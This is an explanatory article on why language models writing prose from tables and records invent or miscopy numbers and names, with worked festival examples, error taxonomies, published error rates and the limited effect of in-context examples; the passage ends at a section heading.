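# Invented Numbers and Names When Language Models Write from Structured Records, and the Effect of In-Context Examples

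## How a language model writes prose from a record, and what counts as an error

Data-to-text generation means writing prose from structured data, for example a weather forecast from measurements, a match report from a table of scores, or a product description from a specification sheet. The structured input, called the record, may be a database row, a table, a JSON object (named fields and their values in a plain text format), or a set of triples, each linking a subject to a value through a property. A text is faithful if it contains only what the record states or implies.

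For decades, programmers used rules and templates to turn records into prose. A template is a sentence with gaps, and the program fills each gap from the matching field. The program cannot print 14 where the field holds 15, but somebody has to write rules for every kind of record. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, needs no such rules. It takes the record and a short instruction and returns fluent prose, but sometimes it gets a number or name wrong even though the right one was in the prompt. Many users try to prevent this by adding worked examples to the prompt, and the evidence on whether that works is mixed.

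Rules can also introduce errors. In a human evaluation in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a rule-based system made fewer small slips, such as misspelled names, than a prompted language model, but it did worse on unsupported facts. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that a language model generated some of the system's training texts, which may already have contained errors.

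### From record to prompt

Take three invented festivals:

| Festival | Concerts | Visitors | Fee in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 | 4,200 | 18 |
| Birch | 9 | 6,100 | 25 |
| Cedar | 15 | 5,300 | |

A language model works on strings of text, so somebody must first write the table out as a string. There are several ways to do it. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, converted the same sets of triples into CSV, JSON and Markdown, three common text formats. Cedar's row could look like any of these:

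```
CSV       Cedar,15,5300,
JSON      {"festival": "Cedar", "concerts": 15, "visitors": 5300, "fee_eur": null}
Triples   Cedar | concerts | 15
          Cedar | visitors | 5300
```

The blank fee is an empty slot in the CSV line and "null" in the JSON object, and the triples omit it entirely. Such details affect the output. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) prompted three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, with fresh records from public data services. When a record lacked units, the models tended to guess them, and identifiers and timestamps often appeared in the prose. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units and deleted irrelevant fields before their final runs.

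A prompt with no worked examples is zero-shot. For Cedar it could read, in full:

```
Describe the festival named at the end in one or two sentences.
Use only facts from the table.

Table:
festival | concerts | visitors | fee in euros
Alder | 12 | 4200 | 18
Birch | 9 | 6100 | 25
Cedar | 15 | 5300 |

Festival: Cedar
Description:
```

The two-shot version adds two in-context examples, also called shots or demonstrations:

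```
Describe the festival named at the end in one or two sentences.
Use only facts from the table.

Table:
festival | concerts | visitors | fee in euros
Alder | 12 | 4200 | 18
Birch | 9 | 6100 | 25
Cedar | 15 | 5300 |

Festival: Alder
Description: Alder had 12 concerts and 4,200 visitors. The fee was 18 euros.

Festival: Birch
Description: Birch had 9 concerts and 6,100 visitors. The fee was 25 euros.

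Festival: Cedar
Description:
```

Both finished descriptions end with a fee, which Cedar's row lacks. Here the examples come from the same table as the festival to be described. More often, each example has its own record. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026), for instance, used prompts with zero, one, three, five and ten examples, each a table followed by a human-written description. Prompts with roughly one to ten examples are called few-shot, and those with dozens or more are called many-shot.

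Each example that includes its own record adds both the record and its text to the prompt, and records vary widely in size. In the benchmark that Song and colleagues used, an entry from the knowledge base Wikidata averages 122 tokens (the word pieces, digits and punctuation marks that a model processes), while a health time series averages 3,742. Ten such time series would take up more than 37,000 tokens, not counting their descriptions. Kasner and Dušek, who had collected these records, used models that accepted 32,000 tokens. They gave up on few-shot prompts because they could not reliably fit even one complete example.

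### Token by token

From the end of the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole description is the product of these steps:

P(text | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × P(t3 | prompt, t1, t2) × ...

The record enters this formula only as part of the prompt. After "Cedar had", a good model gives "15" a high probability, since texts in its training data mostly match the tables beside them. But "14" and "12" also have some probability, and no step checks the number against the record. Longer numbers can take several predictions. The models that Kasner and Dušek tested split numbers into single digits, so 5300 took four. Always picking the most probable token does not remove the problem, because that token can be wrong. In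 their preliminary runs, picking the most probable token and sampling randomly gave output of roughly similar quality.

The words a model has already written also constrain what it writes next. After "The fee was", a number is a far more natural continuation than a statement that the field is blank.

An instruction to stick to the record is just more text in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) told models to use only the triples and keep every number and date unchanged. Some of their records were deliberately false, including one that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, instead. Such overrides seem uncommon, since faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was only about 0.05 points lower for the altered records than for the true ones.

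Diffusion language models start from a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Like left-to-right models, they have no link between field and text. Merimi and colleagues gave the diffusion model LLaDA a table with a film, a year and the role of Evelyn, but no performer, and LLaDA named an actress who had not played the part.

### A faithful text and an unfaithful one

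Here is a faithful description of Cedar:

> Cedar had 15 concerts, the most of the three festivals, and 5,300 visitors.

And here is one with four errors:

> Cedar, held in Graz, had 14 concerts. With 5,300 visitors it was the best attended of the three festivals, and the fee was 20 euros.

| Claim | In the record | Error | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| held in Graz | no field for a city | addition, fabrication | nothing to copy |
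| 14 concerts | 15 | contradiction | copied |
| 5,300 visitors | 5,300 | none | copied |
| best attended | Birch had 6,100 | contradiction | computed |
| fee of 20 euros | blank | addition, fabrication | nothing to copy |

A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with the record. An addition is a statement that has no support in the record, and a fabrication is an addition that gives a specific number or name. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic hallucinations in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. In their basketball example, the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets. A summary that gives "18-4" contradicts the table. A sentence about the team's recent winning streak is an addition because the table doesn't cover the team's other games.

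The other distinction is whether the right value is already in one field, as it is for a copied claim, or the model has to count, sort, add or compare several values, which makes it a computed claim. Cedar's 15 concerts are a count, but the claim is copied because the total is already in the table. If the record listed the concerts one by one, the same sentence would be a computed claim.

A model can mention only what is in the record and still make false statements about it. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four open models write 20 statements per table, such as "most people over 70 are retired". Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of them, mentioned only variables, categories and values that were in the table, but only 48.7% of its statements were true when a program recomputed them.

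A text is unfaithful if it makes claims the record does not support, even if those claims are true. If Cedar's organisers really charged 20 euros, the fee would still be an addition, because the record leaves that field blank. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this rule strictly in *RAGTruth*, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the errors. They counted a claim that a restaurant took credit cards as an error if the input did not mention cards, though annotators could tag such claims as possibly true. They also found that some models read "null" as "no". A model that read Cedar's blank fee field this way would write that entry was free, which the record does not support.

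Some cases don't fit neatly into one class. Merimi and colleagues describe two models that each invented an actor when writing from a record with a film, a year and a role. These are additions by definition, but the automatic checker put the probability of a contradiction above 0.999 for both.

Published classifications also group errors differently. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) shows this by applying three of them to the same sentences. Suppose the record gives a temperature above 22 degrees. "Above 21" follows from the record but is less precise, "above 23" goes beyond it, and "below 22" contradicts it. A scheme that sorts errors into wrong numbers, wrong names and wrong words would put all three under wrong numbers.

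A description of Cedar that omits the visitors is incomplete but still faithful. Selective statements are harder to classify. Kasner and Dušek had a class for misleading claims, and their example is a phone that comes in black, blue and grey but that the text describes as available in black.

### Datasets and measures

Most experiments use one of a few public datasets, in which each record comes with a human-written description, the reference text. Five of them recur in the literature on examples and errors:

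- WebNLG has sets of triples from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and texts that put those triples into words.
- ToTTo has Wikipedia tables with some cells highlighted, and a one-sentence description of those cells.
- WikiBio has Wikipedia infoboxes about people and the opening sentence of each person's article, which often contains facts that are missing from the infobox.
- RotoWire has statistics of basketball games and journalists' summaries of them.
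- LogicNLG has tables and statements that follow from them by counting, comparing or ranking.

When a reference text is available, the easiest test is to measure how closely the output resembles it. BLEU counts the word sequences the two texts share and penalizes outputs that are too short. The other common measures check the output against its source. An entailment score is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the output follows from the record. QAFactEval, developed for summaries, turns phrases of the output into questions, has a model answer them from the source, and scores how well the answers match the original phrases. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. These measures can rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

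LLM judges vary considerably between studies. Kochelka and colleagues had their judge rate each text from 1 to 5 and treat every triple as true, however absurd. Kasner and Dušek used GPT-4 to list each faulty passage with a reason and an error class.

### Errors per claim and errors per text

The unfaithful description of Cedar makes five claims, and four are wrong, so its error rate per claim is 80%. The error rate per text is the share of texts with at least one error, so this description counts as one faulty text whether it has one error or four.

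The share of texts with at least one error can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a text with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 - (1 - p)^n. When p is 2%, this probability is under 10% for 5 claims, about 33% for 20, and 64% for 50. For 95% of 20-claim texts to contain no errors, the model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

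Errors are often not independent and tend to cluster in some texts. An average of 0.4 errors per text (2% of 20 claims) could mean that 40% of texts contain one error each, or that 2% of texts have every claim wrong. Human annotators found an average of 3.18 errors per text in the Llama 2 outputs that Kasner and Dušek collected. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 96% of the texts would have contained at least one, but only 85.6% did. This is partly because weather records were much harder than the rest, with more than eight errors per text.

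Still, the formula shows how a small error rate per statement can leave many sets with an error. In the test by Eida and colleagues, 93.8% of the statements from the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, passed the automatic check. If its errors were independent, 72% of its 20-statement sets would contain at least one false statement. The check was somewhat too strict. People who reviewed a sample put the figure at 96.5%, which would lower the share of faulty sets to about half.

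The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. In the same human annotations, Mistral made more errors per text than Llama 2 (3.85 against 3.18) but had a smaller share of texts with an error (81.2% against 85.6%). Mistral also wrote longer texts, and per 100 tokens it made fewer errors. Niu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe the same 1,033 restaurants and bars:

| Model | Texts with an error | Wrong passages | Wrong passages per 100 words |
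|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 272 | 384 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 290 | 354 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 does better on the number of wrong passages and worse on the other two counts. Both models date from 2023, so the figures don't indicate current error rates, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

Averages on a scale are harder still to convert. A mean mark of 4.9 out of 5 could mean that one text in ten got a 4, or that one in forty got a 1, with all the others perfect. An average entailment score of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of the claims have support. Even error counts in the same unit may not be comparable, because annotators differ in what they mark. In Kasner and Dušek's study, people counted 1.39 errors per text in GPT-3.5's outputs, while GPT-4 counted 2.42. Rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. Measuring the effect of in-context examples requires a single study that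 varies the number of examples and keeps the model, records and scoring fixed.

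## Wrong counts, rankings and totals: values the model must compute

Here are two true statements about the three festivals:

> Cedar was second by attendance. The three festivals put on 36 concerts in all.

Both claims must be computed. A model has to pick out the right cells, sort or add them, and describe the result accurately. A mistake at any of these steps can make the sentence false, even if every festival and figure in it comes from the record.

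### How a computed claim goes wrong

For the ranking, the model needs the visitors column and all three rows: 6,100 for Birch, 5,300 for Cedar and 4,200 for Alder. For the total it needs the concerts column, and 12 + 9 + 15. The table below gives the outcome of a single slip:

| If the model ... | Cedar's rank | Total |
|---|---|---|
| skips Birch's row | first (false) | 27 (false) |
| skips Alder's row | second (still true) | 24 (false) |
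| reads the wrong column | first, by concerts (false) | 15,600, the visitors (false) |
| applies the wrong operation | second, counting from the lowest (still true) | 12, the average (false) |
| picks the wrong words | "second in the country" (no support) | "Cedar had 36 concerts" (false) |

The ranking is still correct after two of the mistakes because Cedar happens to be in the middle. A true sentence therefore does not prove that the model read the table properly.

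A small change in wording can make a claim false. Cedar had the most concerts of the three festivals, but it did not have most of the concerts, since it had 15 out of 36, or about 42%. Blank fields can also cause errors. The average fee is 21.50 euros over the two festivals that list one, but 14.33 euros if the blank is counted as zero.

A model that answers directly has to work out Cedar's rank while it computes the token "second". Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, such as the three attendance figures in order, and then predict the answer from text that includes those steps. This often helps, but an error in the steps carries over into the answer. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often repeated an early misreading instead of going back to the table.

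Their study measured how often models cite a table value wrongly or leave out something they need. One model listed a table's rows but missed only the one for October 23. Another mistook an entry in the "Organization" column for an award. Most of the tests were questions about tables. A response counted as faulty if it had at least one such error, including in the reasoning before the answer. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the share of faulty responses ranged from 5.7% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a rate of 14.0%, which fell only to 12.5% when it was explicitly told not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything. For ToTTo descriptions, Qwen3-8B's rate was 18.5%.

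The study used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge and gave it the correct answers. A manual check found the judge about 93% accurate, so a rate as low as 5.7% is smaller than its error rate of about 7%. The larger gaps between models are more reliable. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses on the Wikipedia questions still ended in the right answer, much as Cedar stays second when the model skips Alder.

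Errors of wording and scope also occur in real output. For *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had open models write statements about Wikipedia tables from early 2025 and asked people to highlight the mistakes. According to one statement, Myanmar had the second-highest number of missing persons after an earthquake, and this number equalled the total for all affected countries. These claims cannot both be true, and the model may have ranked a row of totals as if it were another country. According to another statement, the film *Bird* won more awards than any other film at a festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s own awards.

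The annotators found fewer errors on these new tables than on a comparable set of older ones from LogicNLG, partly because the models wrote fewer sentences that required computation. On the older tables they wrote sentences such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", while on the new ones they more often wrote sentences such as "France is in qualifying group D". The error rate can therefore fall because a model writes simpler statements, even if its counting and ranking have not improved.

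### Statements checked by running code

Eida and colleagues tested computed claims more directly. They had GPT-5.5 make up 100 tables on subjects such as healthcare, sports and household finance, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. The four open-weight models wrote their 20 statements per table under instructions to mix "all", "at least one", "most", "no" and "if ... then" statements and to avoid generalizations that even one row contradicts. The prompt included sentence patterns such as "Most X have property Y", but no example table with statements written from it.

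Each such statement relates two sets of rows. In "most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200", R is the set of patients older than 60 and S is the set of patients with cholesterol above 200. The words then have exact conditions:

- "All R are S" is true if every row in R is also in S.
- "Some R are S" is true if at least one row is in both.
- "No R are S" is true if no row is in both.
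- "Most R are S" is true if |R ∩ S| > |R| / 2, that is, if more than half the rows in R are also in S.

GPT-OSS 120B wrote that most patients older than 60 had cholesterol above 200. The table had six patients in that age group, and three of them had cholesterol above 200, so "most" was false, although "at least half" would have been true. The same model wrote that all patients aged 70 or older had cholesterol above 230, but one of the three such patients in the table had a value of 179. A skipped row seems the most likely cause of this second error, although the output alone cannot confirm it.

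The researchers scored the statements by giving each model its own statements and the table's column names, without the cell values, and having it write a Python function for each statement. Running the function on the table marked the statement true or false. People then labelled the statements for 30 randomly chosen tables per model. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

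| Model | Tables scored | Grounded | True, by code | True, by people (30 tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% |

A statement is grounded if it mentions only variables, entities, categories and values from the table. Nearly all the statements were grounded, including most of the false ones.

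Within each family the larger model did better, but GPT-OSS 20B beat a Llama model more than three times as large, so size alone does not explain the results. Unlike the Llama models, the GPT-OSS models reason before they answer, which may account for some of the gap. The two families also differ in their training, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. The models also attempted different claims. GPT-OSS 20B relied heavily on "all" statements and covered fewer of the requested types than the other models.

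The code and the human labelers agreed on 91.2% of the statements. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the code had marked false, so the automatic figures are mostly too low. Llama 3.1 8B's checkers were the worst. One rejected "most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because one employee had 3.8, which treats "most" as "all". Another searched for a corn farm that used less than 645 kg of fertilizer, found one with 611 kg, and reported it as a violation. Since each model wrote its own checker, its score depends on its coding as well as its reading of tables. The four models rank in the same order under the human labels, though, and the weakest is still 40 points below the strongest.

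Some tables also dropped out. GPT-OSS 20B produced statements for 91 of the 100 tables, and only 78 passed the checking step. Reasoning models sometimes used up their token limit before writing any statements. If this happened more often on difficult tables, the 87.3% is too high.

The tables also had only fifteen rows. A model has more rows to miss in a longer table, so these rates could be worse on a real database. On the other hand, none of the four models was a frontier model. GPT-5.5 made the tables but wrote no statements about them, so the results don't include an error rate for the strongest current systems.

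### Errors in basketball reports

Reports of matches put copied and computed claims side by side in running text, and people have counted the errors in them closely. The most detailed counts are from before large language models took over the task, when researchers trained smaller neural networks on datasets such as RotoWire. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three annotators mark up 21 basketball stories from three such systems. The stories averaged 289 words, and the annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story. A year later, Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, reported on 60 stories from the same three systems:

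| Kind of error | 21 stories (2020) | 60 stories (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 474 |
| Wrong name | 105 | 317 |
| Wrong word | 80 | 334 |
| Misleading in context | 19 | 51 |

These totals describe old systems and are not a guide to current error rates. The annotators also used a different rule, comparing each story with what had actually happened, so a lucky guess about a team's next opponent would have counted as correct even though the record did not mention it.

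Thomson and Reiter describe errors in both copied and computed numbers as common, but don't count the two separately. Half-time scores are an example of computed numbers. The record gave each team's points per quarter, so getting the half-time score required adding two fields. The systems often wrote half-time scores, and these were often made up.

Many of the wrong words were also failed computations. A player has a "double-double" if he reaches ten or more in exactly two of five statistics: points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. A short program could check this, but the annotators found 23 wrong uses of the term in the 60 stories. They marked "led" as an error 40 times, usually because the player or team had not led. One story described the Nets as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" in the first quarter, where both numbers are correct but the teams were tied.

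The phrase "the only other Net to reach double figures" requires even more computation. The system must check that the player is a Net who reached double figures, find every teammate who also did, and confirm that it has already mentioned all of them. Some of this information is in the record, and some is in the text the system has written so far.

Computed claims were also harder for machines to check. For the 2021 study, research teams submitted programs that searched stories for errors. All the fully automatic programs missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in 30 test stories. Of these 84, 26 involved a comparison between two teams and 14 involved the words "only other". Plain counting numbers made up 33% of all errors but only 8% of the 84. An automatic check that mainly compares numbers with table cells can therefore underestimate the errors in a text full of rankings and comparisons.

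### Letting code do the computing

The simplest remedy is to compute the value before the model writes, and to add it to the record. For Cedar, a few lines of code could produce this:

```
{"festival": "Cedar", "concerts": 15, "visitors": 5300, "fee_eur": null,
 "attendance_rank": 2, "festivals_ranked": 3,
 "concerts_at_all_festivals": 36}
```

"Second by attendance" and "36 concerts in all" are now copied claims, although the model can still copy a field wrongly. The field names matter because if the last one were just "total", the model could easily write that Cedar had 36 concerts. The programmer also has to decide what to do in cases the sentence leaves unclear, such as what rank to give two festivals with equal attendance.

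Code can go a step further and choose the words as well. Caut, Rouillard and colleagues (2025), in *Representing data in words*, call their version of this "wordalisation" and apply it to football players, personality tests and survey data about countries. For a footballer, the program compares each statistic x with the average μ and the standard deviation σ among players in the same position:

z = (x - μ) / σ

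It then turns the z-score into a phrase. A score above 1.5 becomes "outstanding", one between -0.5 and 0.5 becomes "average", and one below -1 becomes "poor", with further grades in between. Harry Kane's 2.04 for goals becomes "outstanding" and his -0.72 for assists becomes "below average". The language model writes a short profile from these phrases.

Caut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write texts and then judge whether its own texts drew conclusions that the statistics did not support. It found such conclusions in 91% of texts written without data, 50% of those written from the numbers, and 18% of those written from the phrases. But in 121 responses from 26 people, texts written from the numbers and from the phrases did not differ significantly in faithfulness, although people found those written from the phrases more engaging.

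Even the favourable result provides little evidence about counting or ranking. The prompt with numbers already contained z-scores. Code had therefore done the arithmetic in both cases, so the comparison mostly concerns the step from a number to a word. The wordalisation prompt also included worked examples and background questions and answers, which may have contributed to the gap.

Both approaches require someone to decide in advance which values the text will need. That works for a festival page with a fixed layout, but not when the content is left open. A table with 15 rows has 32,767 possible groups of rows, each of which could have its own total, average and highest value in every column.

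Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Text*, therefore let the model choose the operations and let a program carry them out. The model looks at the tables of a sports match and asks for steps such as selecting rows, filtering, sorting or counting. A Python program runs each step and returns a smaller table, and the process repeats until the model writes a short passage about what is left. The model then merges the passages into a report. The researchers used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and compared the method with several others, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in text. Three annotators counted the facts in reports on ten matches per sport. The last column below is the contradicted share of all the facts they counted:

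| Sport | Method | Supported facts | Contradicted facts | Share contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Chain-of-thought | 10.22 | 2.11 | 17% |
| | Tree-of-Text | 13.33 | 0.44 | 3% |
| | Human journalists | 9.00 | 0.44 | 5% |
| Badminton | Chain-of-thought | 3.67 | 2.33 | 39% |
| | Tree-of-Text | 8.22 | 1.00 | 11% |
| | Human journalists | 3.78 | 0.78 | 17% |
| Baseball | Chain-of-thought | 13.44 | 1.67 | 11% |
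| | Tree-of-Text | 7.11 | 0.89 | 11% |
| | Human journalists | 6.67 | 0.33 | 5% |

In basketball and badminton, the method removed most of the contradictions and added supported facts. In baseball, it halved the contradictions but also nearly halved the supported facts, so each fact was about as likely to be wrong as before. The sample is small, and the annotators did not report additions as a separate class.

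It is also unclear how much of the gain came from exact computation. When Chiang and colleagues removed the operations for selecting tables, rows and columns, performance on badminton dropped sharply. When they removed counting, sorting or filtering, the reports contained fewer facts, but a larger share of those facts matched the tables. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model a small table at a time. The operations don't include addition, so the model would still have to work out a total such as "36 concerts in all" itself. The method also took longer and cost more, at 29 seconds and about 0.6 cents per badminton report, compared with 7 seconds and less than 0.1 cents with chain-of-thought.

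The same experiment included zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts without any code. For these the researchers used an automatic measure, the share of facts extracted from the report that match the tables:

| Sport | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Tree-of-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Badminton | 82.7% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% |
| Baseball | 87.7% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 87.0% |

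The examples changed the result by about a point at most, and each method ran only once. The measure looks for a matching table, column and value, so it mainly tests copied claims. A ranking or total the model computes has no cell to match, so these results don't show whether examples help with computed claims.

Code can also filter a model's statements after they are written. The human labels collected by Eida and colleagues can be used to calculate how well this would work. In the sample of 600 statements from GPT-OSS 120B, people judged 21 to be false. The model's own checking code caught 20 of them but also rejected 14 true statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, the filter would have missed many more false statements. Of its 600 statements, 280 passed, and 32 of those were false.

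## Wrong fees, dates and names: values the model must copy or leave out

Code can compute a ranking or a total and add it to the record as a field, but the model still has to copy that field correctly and leave out anything the record lacks. Cedar's row lists 15 concerts and 5,300 visitors, but the fee is blank, so a faithful description includes the two numbers and gives no fee. Models make mistakes at both tasks, even though neither requires arithmetic.

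Published cases point to four causes, which could lead to errors like these:

| Cause | Possible error | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| A blank field | "The fee was 20 euros." | A typical festival fee |
| Remembered knowledge | "Cedar had 18 concerts." | A text about Cedar in the training data |
| A mix-up of entities | "Cedar had 6,100 visitors." | Birch's row |
| A badly structured or very long record | "Cedar had 15 visitors." | A cell that reads "15 5300", without labels |

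You can rarely tell what caused an error from the wrong sentence alone. If a model gives Cedar's fee as 25 euros, it may have taken the number from Birch's row or produced a common price.

### Blank fields

*RAGTruth*, the collection of annotated model outputs, has the most detailed count of errors from blank fields. Niu and colleagues gave six models from 2023 a JSON record for each of 1,033 restaurants and bars, and told them to write an overview of 100 to 200 words without making up information. The fields included parking, reservations, wifi and takeaway, and most records also had customer reviews.

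Annotators marked 9,290 wrong passages and tagged those that came from a null value, usually because the model had turned "null" into "no":

| Model | Wrong passages | From a null value | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 384 | 69 (18%) | 315 |
| GPT-4 | 354 | 209 (59%) | 145 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,775 | 230 (13%) | 1,545 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,803 | 439 (16%) | 2,364 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,834 | 272 (15%) | 1,562 |
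| Mistral 7B | 2,140 | 423 (20%) | 1,717 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made similar numbers of errors in total, but when errors involving null values are excluded, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many as GPT-3.5. Most of GPT-4's errors came from treating a null value as "no". Whether this is an error depends on the database, because in some databases a blank under "wifi" does mean that there is no wifi. Niu and colleagues counted it as an error because their records normally used "False" or "No" to show that something was absent.

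Whoever prepares the record can remove this ambiguity by writing "unknown" or by deleting the field. But deleting the field does not stop a model from adding facts. The Wikidata records in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* list only two to ten properties of a person, film, company or country. In the texts that the three small open models wrote from these records, annotators found an average of 1.01 additions and 0.11 contradictions per text. For weather forecasts, which contain many numbers, the same models averaged about 4.7 contradictions and 1.9 additions. Models seem to mainly add facts when the record is short and mainly make copying errors when it is a long list of similar numbers.

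Some additions are as specific as an invented fee. In one case from Niu and colleagues, the source included praise for the happy hour at a restaurant called Killer Shrimp but not its times. The model wrote that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Another record listed takeaway at a restaurant, and the model added delivery.

Xu and Wang (2024), in *SPOR*, tested directly whether models fill in missing numbers. They took restaurant records and replaced the number in a price or rating with a placeholder such as "Value A". A faithful text has to repeat the placeholder. If the record gives a rating of "Value B out of 5", for example, a text that says "5 out of 5" contains an invented number. The results for 1,440 such records, averaged over three runs, were:

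| Model | Texts with an invented number | Texts with only the correct placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 57.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2-large | 48.7% | 36.1% |
| T5-large | 1.4% | 95.9% |
| T5-11B | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 99.1% |

Xu and Wang fine-tuned these models on thousands of restaurant descriptions instead of only prompting them. The descriptions contained only 45 distinct field-value pairs, so the same few prices and ratings recurred often, and BART-large and GPT-2-large probably learned to write a familiar number wherever a price or rating belonged. When Xu and Wang hid names instead, in records from WebNLG, at most about 3% of any model's texts contained a hidden name. The models more often dropped or garbled the placeholder, in 10% to 21% of texts.

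The zeros for Mistral and Llama 2 come from a test in which the models had a placeholder to copy. Cedar's fee is blank, which leaves them nothing to copy, so the test does not show what they would write about it.

### Remembered knowledge

Facts that a model learned in training can also replace the values in a record. For example, Llama 4 Scout dated a battle to 1620 when the record gave 2013. Another record in that study, by Kochelka and colleagues, gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl. The model rejected the date because Kryl had not yet been born.

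Models can also add memorized facts that are not in the record. In Kasner and Dušek's study, Llama 2 wrote that the company Driven Brands was founded in 1996 and has its headquarters in Charlotte, North Carolina. GPT-4, as the judge, marked both claims as impossible to check against the record. The human annotator marked other words in the text but missed these two claims. Such additions are easy to overlook because they sound plausible, and some are true. Of the passages Niu and colleagues marked as wrong in their business descriptions, they tagged about 10% as possibly true.

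To find out how often memory overrides the record, Kochelka and colleagues compared three versions of the same records. They started with true facts about Czech and Slovak topics, in sets of one to nine triples. For the altered version they swapped names, places and dates for others of the same type, and for the fictional version they used invented ones. Nine open-weight models then put the triples into words in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompts contained no in-context examples. These are the average faithfulness scores out of 5 from their main judge, the model Kimi K3, for the 912 items that existed in all three versions:

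| Models | True | Fictional | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Altering the facts lowered the average by 0.049 points. The fictional records serve as a control, because a model cannot remember anything about newly invented people and places. If memory often overrode the record, the altered records should score much lower than the fictional ones, but the difference is only about 0.02 points. Even that may be partly because absurd facts are awkward to write about.

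The models may not have known the true facts, and a model that never learned the date of a battle cannot correct it. Kochelka and colleagues checked this by asking each model whether a record was true, altered or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so the models missed many of the changes. But the large models were almost as faithful to records they had classified as altered (4.92) as to those they had classified as true (4.94). Overrides therefore seem rare in the large models even when they can tell that something is wrong. The study deliberately used local facts, so overrides could still be more common for famous ones.

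A stronger instruction did not help. When the researchers told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it contradicted their prior knowledge, the average score fell by 0.012 points. Llama 4 Scout, which had corrected the battle's date, dropped from 4.77 to 4.59.

An earlier experiment with the same three kinds of record also offers little evidence that false records cause more errors. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, had GPT-3.5 describe people from 70 sets of seven triples, each in true, altered and fictional versions. The prompt had no examples and told the model not to add any other information. The researchers checked the texts themselves because crowdworkers hardly agreed about which triples the texts expressed.

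| Records | Contradicted triples (of 490) | Omitted triples (of 490) | Texts with an addition (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| Altered | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Fictional | 9 | 13 | 9 |

GPT-3.5 contradicted the true records most often, the opposite of what one would expect if it were correcting false ones. The numbers are small, and the reason is unclear. The model's knowledge did seem to affect the kind of error it made, since it left out more of the fictional facts.

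Additions were about as common for fictional people as for real ones, so remembered facts cannot explain most of them. Axelsson and Skantze list all 31 additions. One text gave 1946 as the year of a death, although no triple contained that year. Most of the others introduced an unsupported link between facts. Several texts used "was survived by" for a spouse, child or parent when the record only listed the relative. Another text put someone's work for a company before their time as president, although the record did not include the order. These phrases and sequences are standard in biographies, and a model that has learned to write biographies will tend to produce them whether or not the record supports them.

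### Values attached to the wrong entity

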